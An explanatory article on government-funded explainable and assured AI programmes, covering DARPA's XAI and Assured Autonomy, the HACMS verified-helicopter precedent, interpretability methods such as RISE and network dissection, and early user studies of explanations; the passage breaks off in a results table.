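# Government programmes for explainable and assured AI, and what they achieved

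## What explainable and assured AI mean, and why governments paid for them

Explainable artificial intelligence (AI) is research that tries to let people understand why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. Assured AI research tries to establish that such a system will do its job safely. Both address the difficulty of inspecting machine-learning systems. Programmers write ordinary software as rules that other programmers can read. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical structure, most often a deep neural network, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A big network has millions or billions of these numbers, and even its makers can learn very little from reading them about why it works or where it will fail.

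Since 2016, three government programmes have funded work on explainable or assured AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense, ran Explainable AI and then Assured Autonomy. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) followed in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, which aimed to require mathematical proof of safety.

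### An analyst and an engineer

An intelligence analyst with far more pictures and video than anyone could look through may use a trained network to sort them and flag images worth a report. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the briefing that presented DARPA's first programme to bidders, Gunning (2016) used this situation as one of two test problems and listed what such a user would want to ask: why the system chose this and not something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The analyst can't learn any of this from the network's output, which is a label and perhaps a score. If the network flags a lorry park, it may have responded to the lorries, or equally to the dusty ground under most of the lorries in its training pictures, in which case it will also flag the next empty patch of dust. The score can look the same either way,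 and the analyst still has to decide whether to report the find.

Gunning wanted users to "appropriately trust" such systems, so a good explanation should sometimes lower the analyst's trust. In the planned test, people would therefore use the explanations to tell recommendations worth pursuing from false alarms.

The engineer's difficulty comes earlier, before anyone uses the system. An aircraft might steer itself along a taxiway using a camera and a network that estimates from each frame how far the aircraft has strayed from the centre line. DARPA (2020) reported a similar real case, in which teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing to try their safety tools on an aircraft during ground operations. Somebody has to certify such a machine. Sandeep Neema, who managed Assured Autonomy, explained in the programme's announcement by DARPA (2017) that engineers had traditionally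 done this by following strict design standards and then testing. Those standards were written for systems that stop changing once they enter service and that mostly have a human in the loop.

The obvious substitute is to show that the machine has no more accidents than a human operator, but according to DARPA, that method alone would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials but gives little confidence about rare fatal events. An engineer may therefore have a network that performs very well in every trial and still lack any accepted form of evidence that it is safe.

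Both difficulties kept the Department of Defense from comfortably using the systems it could build. DARPA still gives this reason, including for its later CLARA programme. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, the agency says that machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, and that this slows its adoption in critical military work.

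### The terms, on one loan

A hypothetical loan applicant earns £30,000 a year and has missed two payments. Bank A uses a scorecard that gives one point for each £10,000 of income, subtracts one for each missed payment, and requires two points for approval. The applicant scores one, so the bank refuses the loan. The scorecard is an **inherently interpretable model**, meaning that its own structure is simple or constrained enough to serve as its explanation. Anyone can redo the sum and see that the bank would have approved the loan with one fewer missed payment.

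Bank B feeds the same application, along with several years of bank transactions, into a neural network with a few million adjustable numbers. The network gives a 43% chance of default, and the bank rejects the application. The network is a **black-box model**, meaning that people cannot follow its computation well enough to say why it gave an output, even if the bank publishes all of the network's numbers.

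Bank B's customers complain, so the bank buys a second program. This program changes the application a little at a time, reruns the network on each altered copy, and reports that the missed payments affected the result most. Its report is a **post-hoc explanation**, an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. (For images, the usual form is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that most affected the output.) The report may be accurate, but it may also hold only for applicants close to this one, or fail to show that the network was using some pattern in the transactions that happens to accompany missed payments. Bank A's explanation cannot misrepresent the decision in this way, because the scorecard that provides the explanation also made the decision.

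**Formal verification** is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property, called the **specification**, for every input or situation covered. A bank might want to guarantee that an extra missed payment never turns a refusal into an approval. For the scorecard, the proof takes one line because missed payments only subtract from the score. For the network, someone has to prove that no possible application breaks the rule, and testing a million applications is not enough to prove that.

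*Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses the claim that a verifier proves as *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that the model *M* satisfies the property *P*. When the system acts in the world, the claim becomes *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, where *E* is an explicit description of the environment. For the taxiing aircraft, *E* has to describe the light, the weather, worn paint and other vehicles, and the proof does not apply to any situation that *E* leaves out.

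**Assurance** is the broader term. It means justified confidence, based on proofs, tests and monitoring together, that a system is safe and works as intended. Engineers usually present it as an assurance case, a tree of claims with evidence at the ends of the branches. DARPA drew such a tree in its briefing to bidders for Assured Autonomy and noted that existing methods applied "only to non-learning systems operating in well-characterized environments". The agency wanted continual assurance instead. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, defines this as assurance given provisionally at design time and then monitored, updated and evaluated while the system runs. DARPA uses the term "learning-enabled component" for a part whose behaviour comes from data.

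Explanation and assurance are easily confused, but either can exist without the other. For example, an analyst may fully understand why a system fails, and an engineer may have a valid proof about a network that nobody understands.

### How an agency of the DARPA type works

President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. It runs no laboratories. About a hundred programme managers spend roughly $3 billion a year, mainly through contracts with companies, universities and other research bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Managers generally stay three to five years. Their ID badges prominently display the expiry date (DARPA, 2016).

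A DARPA programme manager must defend an idea against eight standard questions, the Heilmeier Catechism. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes them as a way to decide whether the risk is worth taking. If the office director and the agency's director agree, the manager gets the money. Peer review is optional, whereas the National Science Foundation requires it. The manager then splits the programme into technical areas, each with its own contractors, and into phases with milestones. Explainable AI, for example, had one area for teams building systems and another for a team studying the psychology of explanation.

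DARPA does use its power to cancel programmes. At the end of 2015 it stopped developing the launch vehicle for ALASA, a programme to launch small satellites from an aircraft, after tests showed that the new propellant it depended on was dangerously volatile. Critics fairly complain that, with a quarter of its managers leaving each year, the agency can forget what it has already tried. The Congressional Research Service notes that DARPA generally funds an idea just long enough to find out whether it is feasible. Its programmes are therefore hard to judge when they close, because most of their value depends on whether anyone else continues the work.

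The UK deliberately modelled ARIA on DARPA. The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) committed £800 million to a body built on the principles of ARPA, as DARPA was first called, with fixed-term managers who could start and stop projects at will. It also warned that most programmes might fail. The main difference is that ARIA has no defence ministry as its customer, and ministers do not choose its subjects. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* explains that the agency's managers, called Programme Directors, are typically appointed for three years, with a possible two more. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, reported that Kathleen Fisher would become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. At DARPA she was one of the managers of HACMS, which ARIA later used as a model and which did more than any other programme to persuade people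 that proof could protect a real machine.

### The precedent: a helicopter that hackers could not take over

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme was based on the premise that attackers get into vehicles mostly through ordinary programming errors, such as a program writing past the end of its allotted memory, and that mathematical methods could rule out whole classes of these errors. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is the fullest account. All three managed the programme at some point, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*, so they are hardly neutral. The better evidence is the work of the red team, professional penetration testers whom the programme employed to break what the researchers built.

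DARPA set terms that favoured the attackers. The red team had the source code, all the design documents and six weeks for each attempt, though physical access was off limits and everyone assumed the hardware was correct. The aircraft researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter, which anyone on the programme could study, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, the red team broke into both easily. They cut the quadcopter off from its operator in mid-flight and flew it themselves. They compromised the helicopter within an hour, according to the aircraft team's own report, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues.

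The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language that Galois designed to prevent the usual memory errors. For instance, Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, and every array has a fixed length. The team also proved that the whole system was memory safe, that it would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any well-formed, authenticated message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. After six weeks, the red team had found no way to break in.

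The second phase was harder because Fisher and colleagues wanted to mimic real aircraft, where rewriting all the software is impractical. The researchers put unverified camera software on the computer that handles communication with the ground and gave the red team full administrator rights over that software. A microkernel called seL4 separated it from the rest of the aircraft. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls which memory and devices each program can access. The red team destroyed the camera application but could not get into the rest of the aircraft's systems. They repeated the attack on the quadcopter in flight and later, according to DARPA, on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard. In the last phase, which Cofer and colleagues describe, the helicopter also withstood a malicious USB device and a simulated supply-chain attack that started from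 malicious code in the camera's software.

seL4 made this possible, and its price explains why engineers do not prove everything. It consists of about 10,000 lines of C. The proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of program. Fisher and colleagues put the design and programming at two person-years, the proof at eleven, and improvements to the proof tools at nine more. The running cost was small by comparison: on the standard benchmark for passing a message between programs, seL4 needed 227 processor cycles against 206 for an unverified rival. As for HACMS itself, Computerworld gave the aircraft team's budget as $18 million over four and a half years, and Security Affairs, a trade site, put the estimate for the whole programme at $60 million.

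The team had proved less than the word "unhackable" suggests. Only some parts, most notably seL4, had a proof of full correctness. The helicopter's flight-control computer still ran an unverified commercial operating system, protected by the verified one. The team also assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, including one that would crash the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) examines this gap, using commands that look harmless but still bring a drone down. A proof covers only what its specification mentions, and holds only if its assumptions do. Within those limits the result was strong, and it lasted. At a later DEF CON, the hackers' convention, DARPA invited anyone to attack the quadcopter and nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

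### Why the result did not carry over to learned components

The analogy with AI breaks down because the taxiing aircraft relies on its vision system to steer. In HACMS, the vision software was untrusted and isolated, and the aircraft could fly without it. A verified microkernel would stop a faulty network from overwriting the flight controls, but it would still pass on the network's estimate that the aircraft is on the centre line when it is heading for the grass.

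The first obstacle to proving the network itself correct is writing the specification. Fisher and colleagues admit that specifying what a correct microkernel does is long and painful work, but people can do it. For a perception component, *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced one of the toolkits that DARPA's researchers later tried with Boeing, calls the task "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Nobody can state, as a condition on pixels, what makes something a pedestrian, which is largely why networks learn it from examples. The toolkit instead specifies how the whole vehicle should behave and looks for situations in which a perception error makes the vehicle violate that specification.

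The methods that made HACMS practical are also unavailable for neural networks. One of its main lessons was to avoid verifying existing code and to write the program and the proof together, choosing at each step whatever made the proof easier. In a neural network, those choices are made by training, which optimises for accuracy rather than ease of proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling the learned system, building proof engines that can handle it, and designing systems that are correct by construction. Versions of most of these arose in verifying seL4, but a street is much harder to model as a car's environment than the processor and memory that surrounded seL4.

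Late in HACMS, the researchers gave both aircraft a verified geofence, a small program that overrides everything else when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area. It works regardless of what went wrong in the rest of the software, so it would work just as well if that software included a neural network.

### Three tests of whether the gap has narrowed

Black-box deep learning usually performed better than systems that people can understand or prove things about, and the programmes' backers hoped to close the gap between the two. Whether they succeeded depends on the measure, and three measures seem fair.

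A transparent or verified system should perform nearly as well as the best available black box on the same data. Gunning built this condition into the Explainable AI programme by asking for more explainable models that kept "a high level of learning performance". His chart of accuracy against explainability labelled the explainability axis "notional", so the trade-off that the programme meant to improve was, at that point, an informed sketch. Post-hoc explanation meets the condition automatically because it leaves the black box in place, but for the same reason it does nothing to close the performance gap between transparent models and black boxes. It should be judged on whether its explanations are true and whether they help anyone.

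*Size of the system that can be verified.* Fisher and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the strongest proof methods could handle programs of around 100,000 lines. For a neural network, size has to be counted in neurons or parameters instead, because the program may be short while its behaviour depends on the learned numbers. Sizes are comparable only when the property being proved is the same, since a weak enough property can be proved for systems of almost any size. Facebook's tool INFER checked millions of lines of code a day or more, but it proved only the absence of two kinds of error.

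A funded demonstration shows that something can work, but it counts for more when people outside the programme come to depend on the result. Even HACMS has a mixed record on this measure. DARPA reports that it applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress told the Pentagon to study the methods. But many of the programme's later projects with military systems produced only a report, sometimes with a trial on one part of the system. seL4 did better, and companies were adopting it by 2017. Fisher and colleagues compared it with seven other verified systems, and all of them except one compiler were still research prototypes at that time.

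## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021: the plan and the methods it paid for

DARPA drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), published midway through the research, gives the fullest list of the funded work and covers all eleven teams that were building systems. Gunning managed the programme and Aha led its evaluation, so their article is a better record of what the teams were trying to build than of how well it worked.

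Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can give a human user their reasons, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They had in mind users who depend on such systems at work but are not machine-learning experts. Early in the programme, a US intelligence analyst told Gunning that software picked out the items for her to investigate, but she had to put her name on any recommendation that went forward and would take the blame if it was wrong. Gunning recounted this in an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, where he also said he was glad that the programme had left tools for AI developers to other people.

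This choice of user affected what would count as success. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations. A black-box model can meet that goal if its explanation leaves the analyst better informed. DARPA also had a historical reason not to insist on transparency. Early AI programs worked by logical inference and could print out every step. Researchers worked hard to turn those printouts into explanations, but users still found them difficult to understand, because a summary of a program's inner workings often doesn't answer the user's question.

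### Test problems, timetable and budget

DARPA asked for systems in two areas. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as the intersection of two important kinds of machine learning and two operational needs, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

The data analytics area covered systems for intelligence analysts that learn to classify events in a mixture of video, images, text and other records. Such a system might, for instance, flag a scene as two trucks performing a loading activity. Gunning asked bidders for problems that needed meaningful explanations, which told the analyst more than anyone could see by watching the video.

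The other area, autonomy, used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually learns a policy, or rule for choosing its next action. The suggested setting was ArduPilot, a drone autopilot that comes with a simulator. After each mission the operator would review the system's explanations and decide which future tasks to give it. Gunning told bidders to explain only high-level decisions, such as where to search next, and to leave out low-level motor control. One team's simulated system searched for lost hikers in a national park.

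The teams started in May 2017. In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, each team picked its own test problem within one or both areas, while the Naval Research Laboratory worked with a team of psychologists on a common way of measuring explanations. A second phase of 30 months was meant to test the systems on shared problems, and Gunning told TechTalks that he expected to settle on four or five. Until then nobody could rank the teams' results, because there was no common score for a system that answers questions about photographs and one that plays an Atari game.

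The budget is partly public. DARPA put $11.1 million into the programme in the 2017 fiscal year, according to the February 2018 edition of its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, which accounts for the agency's applied research. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These add up to about $73 million, or $47 million without the 2020 request. The real total could be higher, because the programme continued into the 2021 fiscal year, which the sum leaves out. It could also be lower, because DARPA did not always get what it asked for. It had requested $22 million for 2019, $3.2 million more than the amount later listed.

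These figures fit the $800,000 to $2 million a year per team that Gunning had told bidders to expect. Eleven teams at those rates would cost between $9 million and $22 million a year. This was an ordinary programme by DARPA's standards, and it cost roughly as much as the estimate for HACMS.

### The assumption that accurate models are the hardest to explain

In 2016, Gunning showed bidders a chart that plots families of machine-learning methods by accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is at the top left, as the most accurate family and the least explainable. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are at the bottom right. The families in between include random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and Bayesian networks, which record how likely each fact is given certain others. The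 chart implies that choosing a more explainable model means giving up accuracy.

Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019 with more cautious wording than the drawing suggests. They wrote that there "seems to be" a tension between performance and explainability, and that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. The graph was still only a sketch, and its single sloping band of points could not show how heavily the size of the trade-off depends on the data. Where each column of a table already means something, as with income and missed payments, a short scorecard may perform as well as a neural network, or nearly as well. With photographs, the inputs are millions of pixel values that mean nothing individually, and nobody knows how to write a scorecard for them.

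DARPA took its test problems almost entirely from video, photographs, driving simulators and strategy games. Deep learning had its largest lead over other methods in these fields, so the programme's assumption was most likely to be true there. This choice was reasonable for an agency whose analysts look at images, but the results provide little evidence about loans, medical records or other tables of meaningful numbers, where the assumption was always more doubtful.

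### Three strategies

Gunning derived three strategies from the chart. The first is to start with an accurate model and make it more explainable, which moves it to the right on the chart. The second is to start with an explainable model and make it more accurate, which moves it up. The third is to leave the accurate model unchanged and build something explainable alongside it.

*Deep explanation* was DARPA's name for altering deep learning so that a network learned features that people could recognise, or produced explanations along with its answers. Researchers could change almost anything about how the network was made, including its training data, its layers and the quantity that training tries to minimise. They could also train a second network to explain the first. In DARPA's example, a system identifies a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on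 its crown. Gunning and Aha point out that such an explainer need not identify the features that the original network used. This is a serious weakness, because the explanation may be true of the bird even if the network recognised it by the bark of the tree.

Under the strategy called *interpretable models*, researchers would keep to models with a readable structure and make them better at hard problems. Gunning and Aha's examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules with probabilities attached, and grammars that describe an object as an arrangement of parts. By January 2019, Gunning was describing this strategy to TechTalks more modestly, as supplementing deep learning with models that people can understand.

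In *model induction*, the researcher studies the accurate model as a black box, without changing it. They vary its inputs, record its outputs, and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. One of DARPA's starting points was LIME, a 2016 method that does this for one prediction at a time. Model induction works on any system, including one the researcher did not build and cannot inspect, but it cannot make the black box itself any more explainable.

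### What the eleven teams built

One of DARPA's three strategies, deep explanation, covers both inherently interpretable models and explained black boxes, so it is better to sort the teams by which part of the system made the decision. A team built an interpretable learner if a readable structure made the decision. If a deep network made the decision and something else accounted for it, the team explained a black box, even if it had altered the network to make it easier to explain. The table sorts the teams this way, using Gunning and Aha's descriptions.

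| Class | Team | What made the decision | Where the explanation came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable learner | University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models, in some versions joined to neural networks | The model itself |
| Interpretable learner | UCLA | And-Or graphs resting on neural-network features | The graph itself, through a dialogue with the user |
| Both | Carnegie Mellon | Some policies designed to be explainable, some existing black boxes | The policy itself, or an analysis of its behaviour and training data |
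| Both | UC Berkeley | Deep networks, some of them assembled from separate modules | The arrangement of the modules, a second network, or saliency maps |
| Explained black box | Charles River Analytics | Deep network | A causal model inferred from experiments on the network |
| Explained black box | Oregon State | Deep networks placed at the choice points of a human-written program | A further network trained to summarise each one |
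| Explained black box | PARC | Deep network controlling a simulated drone | Simpler policies built to match the network's own |
| Explained black box | SRI International | Deep network that weights parts of its input | The weights, with retrieved pictures and text as evidence |
| Explained black box | Raytheon BBN | Deep network | Labels for its internal units, heat maps and similar training cases |
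| Explained black box | Texas A&M | Deep network | A simpler model trained to mimic it |
| Explained black box | Rutgers | Many kinds of model, including deep networks | A few training examples chosen to show what the model had learned |
| **Tally** | **11 teams** | **2 interpretable learners, 2 both, 7 explained black boxes** | |

The two teams in the middle are the hardest to place. Gunning and Aha credit Berkeley with building structures that are "inherently understandable", meaning networks built from modules that each handle one step of a question. A person can read the order of the steps, but every module is still a neural network, so a strict reader would move Berkeley down to the last group. SRI also used modular networks, so a more lenient reader would move it up. The first group has two teams either way, and even they relied on neural networks for part of the work.

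The seven black-box teams took different approaches. Rutgers and Texas A&M produced clearly post-hoc explanations. SRI's weights are part of the network and exist while it computes the answer, so they are more likely to reflect how it got there. Oregon State's design is harder to classify. Its programmers wrote most of an agent's behaviour as ordinary code and left certain decisions for a deep network to learn. The code is readable, but Gunning and Aha call the networks "inherently unexplainable", and the team had to train more networks to describe them, then ask experts to name what those further networks had picked out.

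The tally counts teams rather than dollars, because DARPA's budget documents do not divide the programme's money among them. It also records intentions partway through the programme. Even so, it is lopsided towards deep learning, probably in large part for a reason Gunning gave TechTalks. He said that deep learning was becoming prominent when the programme started and was "the only game in town" by early 2019. He did not want to finish four years later with methods for a kind of model that nobody used any more. Given that worry, and bids from researchers who mostly worked on deep learning, DARPA was likely to fund ways to explain it.

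### RISE: hide parts of the picture and watch the score

RISE is the programme's clearest example of explaining a model without access to its internals. According to TechTalks, researchers at Boston University developed it under the programme, as part of the group that Berkeley led. It produces a saliency map for any image classifier by repeatedly hiding random parts of the picture and recording how the network's score changes.

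Suppose a picture has only four cells, containing a lorry, some sky, a patch of dusty ground and a fence, and a network scores the whole picture for "lorry". RISE covers part of the picture with a mask and records the network's score for what is left. With two cells visible at a time there are six possible masks, and an invented network might score them as follows.

| Cells left visible | Score for "lorry" |
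|---|---|
| Lorry and sky | 0.4 |
| Lorry and dust | 0.9 |
| Lorry and fence | 0.4 |
| Sky and dust | 0.6 |
| Sky and fence | 0.1 |
| Dust and fence | 0.6 |

For each cell, RISE then averages the scores of all the masks that left the cell visible. The lorry was visible in the first three, so its value is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or 0.57. The dust gets (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 3, or 0.70. The sky and the fence get 0.37 each. These four numbers, coloured from low to high, form the saliency map, and the dust is the brightest cell. An analyst who sees the map learns that the network depends more on the dust than on the lorry and has good reason to doubt its next alert.

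In symbols, the value of a cell *c* is

*S*(*c*) = Σ *M*ᵢ(*c*) · *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) ÷ Σ *M*ᵢ(*c*)

where *I* is the image, *M*ᵢ is the *i*-th mask, with 1 for a visible cell and 0 for a hidden one, *I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ is the image with that mask over it, and *f* is the network's score. Both sums run over all the masks.

The sky and the fence score 0.37, even though they don't affect this network's output, because whenever either is visible, so is another cell, often the dust or the lorry. Only the differences between the cells' scores are informative.

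A real photograph has too many possible masks to try them all, so RISE draws them at random, which adds noise. Suppose RISE drew only three masks from the table: lorry and dust, sky and dust, and lorry and fence. The lorry would get 0.65 and the sky 0.60, but the sky would score that high only because it happened to appear with the dust. Drawing many more masks, usually thousands, reduces the noise, but each one requires a full run of the network. RISE also makes its masks out of coarse blocks with blurred edges instead of hiding single pixels, because a network can easily recognise a lorry with a few pixels missing, so the score would hardly change.

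Gunning told TechTalks that the researchers "just experiment with the input", so RISE works even on a network whose internals a contractor refuses to disclose. But the map shows only which parts of the image affected the network's output, and the analyst has to guess why they did. The dust might matter for its colour, its texture or the tyre tracks in it. Other teams in the Berkeley group tried to solve this by pairing RISE with a second network that described the important features in words, which raises the same doubt as the woodpecker's red spot.

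### Network dissection: match the network's parts to words

Members of the Raytheon BBN team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on network dissection, which matches neurons inside a network to concepts that people can name. Gunning presented it in the November 2017 programme update. Gunning and Aha trace this approach to a 2015 paper by a group that included Antonio Torralba, who then joined the BBN team, and they acknowledge that such techniques already existed when DARPA planned the programme.

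A network for images contains many hidden units, each of which computes something between the input and the final answer. For a given picture, a unit produces a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the unit finds the pattern it responds to. Training settles what that pattern is, and nobody tells the researchers. Network dissection tries to find out in four steps:

1. People go through a large set of pictures and outline every wheel, patch of grass, striped surface and so on, which gives the researchers a dictionary of concepts with their exact locations.
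2. The researchers run all of these pictures through the trained network and record where one unit responds most strongly, ignoring its weaker responses.
3. They compare those places with the outlines of each concept in the dictionary.
4. They label the unit with the concept that fits best, as long as the fit is good enough, and move on to the next unit.

Fit is the area shared by the unit's responses and the human outlines, divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose that a unit responds strongly over 80 squares of a test set, that people have outlined wheels over 100 squares, and that 60 squares belong to both. The two cover 80 + 100 − 60 = 120 squares, so the fit is 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5. If the test set also has 400 squares of road and the unit responds on 20 of them, its fit with "road" is only 20 ÷ 460, or about 0.04, so the researchers call it a wheel unit. Dividing by the total area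 keeps a concept that covers half of every picture, such as sky, from scoring highest just because it is large.

Raytheon BBN wanted to build sentences out of these labels. If the units for wheels and handlebars were active when the network answered "bicycle", the system could generate the explanation that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Gunning's slides also show what the team called an audit trail, a diagram that traces the most strongly activated path back through the network from one answer. The test network in those slides was a version of the image classifier AlexNet trained to recognise places.

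These explanations have a firmer basis than sentences from a second network, because they refer to events inside the network that made the decision. They do not prove that the decision depended on those events, since a wheel unit can be active while the answer depends on other units. To rule this out, a researcher has to switch the unit off and see whether the answer changes, which matching alone does not do. The dictionary also limits the method. A unit that responds to something nobody outlined, or to a pattern with no name, goes unlabelled or gets the nearest wrong label. A network may also spread one concept over many units, none of which fits it well alone.

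DARPA classified this work as deep explanation. The method examines the network's internals but, in the form described here, does not change the network. Like RISE, it produces a post-hoc explanation, but the two methods' explanations refer to different things.

### Two learners that people can read

The team at the University of Texas at Dallas instead chose a family of models that Gunning listed as interpretable and "non-deep learning", which the team called tractable probabilistic logic models. These include decision trees and several less familiar relatives, and they all describe how likely various combinations of facts are. "Tractable" means that a computer can work out the exact answer to a question about those likelihoods in a reasonable time. This is not true of probabilistic models in general, because 30 yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations, and an exact answer may require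 adding up a large share of them. Tractable models are structured so that a computer can find the answer in a single pass through the model, using only sums and products.

The team tested its system on videos of people cooking, and a toy version of that task shows what the structure makes possible. Suppose a model has learned from past videos that a knife is in use 40% of the time. When a knife is in use, the cook is slicing 90% of the time and a chopping board is present 80% of the time. Without a knife, those figures are 5% and 30%. To simplify the arithmetic, the toy model treats slicing and the board as unrelated once it is known whether a knife is in use.

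In a new video the board is plainly visible, but the cook's arm hides whatever is in the other hand. The model considers both possibilities:

- *Knife:* 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for seeing the board, and 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.288 for seeing the board while the cook is slicing.
- *No knife:* 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the board, and 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009 for the board and slicing.

The chance that the cook is slicing, given the board, is therefore (0.288 + 0.009) ÷ (0.32 + 0.18), or about 59%.

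The system can explain its answer using the same sum that produced it. Nearly all of the 59% comes from the branch with the knife, so the system can report that slicing is likely because a knife is usually present when there is a board. It can also show that the figure would rise to 90% if someone confirmed the knife and drop to 5% if someone ruled it out. This requires neither a second program to infer the reasons nor thousands of masked copies of the video. A user who knows that this particular cook also slices cheese with a wire can correct the relevant number. Gunning and Aha write that the team's interface let users debug the model and suggest alternative explanations. According to Gunning's slides, users could also add their own background knowledge.

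This approach is not a complete answer to black-box deep learning, for two reasons. First, another system has to identify objects such as a chopping board from the pixels, and for video that system is normally a neural network. Gunning and Aha mention that the Dallas team worked out ways to combine its models with neural networks, but in any such system only the reasoning after the network's output is readable. If the network mistakes a baking tray for a board, the model will give a clear and faithful explanation of a wrong conclusion. Second, the models can be large. A person can check a model with one branch by hand, but a useful one may have many thousands of branches. Each step is still simple, but the user needs software to pick out the steps that matter.

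UCLA's And-Or graphs have the same strengths and face the same obstacle. They work like a grammar for scenes and activities. An "and" node splits a whole into parts that must all be present, and an "or" node offers alternatives. Making tea, for example, requires boiling water *and* pouring it over the leaves, and the cook can boil the water in a kettle *or* a pan. To interpret a video, the system chooses one branch at each "or" and records its interpretation as a parse graph. A separate component, the explainer, answers the user's questions in a dialogue, using the relevant part of the graph. It can identify which parts the system recognised, and explain what would have happened if someone had acted differently and why one action was worth more than another. UCLA demonstrated the system on a network of video cameras and on simulated robots doing household tasks. The lowest level of the graph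 relied on features from deep networks.

Showing that either team's approach was closing the gap required a comparison of accuracy, and the programme planned one. The first item on its list of measurements is the performance of each learned model compared with the best non-explainable system for the same task. Gunning and Aha, writing after the first round of evaluations, give no such figure for Dallas, UCLA or any other team. The closest they come is saying that Texas A&M's detector of false information, in which a deep network made the predictions, kept its performance "competitive".

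## What the Explainable AI programme learned from its users, 2018 to 2021

Gunning and Aha argued that an explanation is only as effective as the help it gives a person, though they admitted that automatic measurement would be convenient. The programme therefore had to test its explanations on people, and by the time it closed, its researchers had run studies with about 12,700 participants, according to the retrospective by Gunning and colleagues.

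### Four measures and four conditions

DARPA's framework had four main measures:

- *User satisfaction* is how clear and how useful people say the explanation is.
- The user's *mental model* is their understanding of how the system works. Experimenters test it by asking why the system made a decision, where it is weak, or what it will do next.
- *Task performance* is how well people do the job with the system's help.
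- *Appropriate trust* means relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

Teams could earn extra credit if their users could also find and correct the system's errors.

An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. An analyst may call a saliency map clear and useful but miss that its brightest patch is dusty ground, and so keep reporting empty lorry parks. Another may understand that the network responds to dust but spend so long on each map that she gets through half as many pictures.

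A team of psychologists led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition worked out how the measures fit together. It included researchers from Michigan Technological University and the firm MacroCognition. In their account, an explanation changes the user's mental model, which helps or harms the user's performance, and the user comes to trust the system, rightly or wrongly, as a result of both. Experimenters can test each step separately. The psychologists also drew up criteria for a good explanation from the philosophy of science and psychology, and collected real cases of people explaining complicated systems to each other. They wanted users to explore cases at the edge of a system's ability, including ways to fool it, so that they would learn when to doubt it.

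The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's official evaluator, used this work to write a template for the teams' experiments, with four conditions. Some people would use the system with its explanations, some would use it without them, and some would get only part of each explanation, so that the team could see which part mattered. A control group would use the best available system that could not produce explanations. This last condition matters most for measuring the gap with black-box models, because explanations might help a team's users a great deal and still leave them worse off than people using a more accurate system without explanations.

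Each team ran its own experiment, and the first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018.

### Deciding which answers to believe

SRI's team tested explanations with a guessing game. The computer picked a secret photograph from a set of similar ones, and the player tried to identify it by asking questions such as how many people were in it. A neural network answered, often wrongly, so the player had to decide which answers to believe.

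Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) recruited 69 online workers for *Can You Explain That?*, who played 1,469 games with five photographs in each. One group saw heat maps of the areas and objects the network weighted most heavily. Another saw the network's answers to five related questions, which could expose a mistake by contradicting each other or the picture. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw no explanations. The first three groups alternated between blocks of games with and without explanations.

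| Explanation | Games won with it | Games the same workers won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Related questions | 71.5% | 64.5% |
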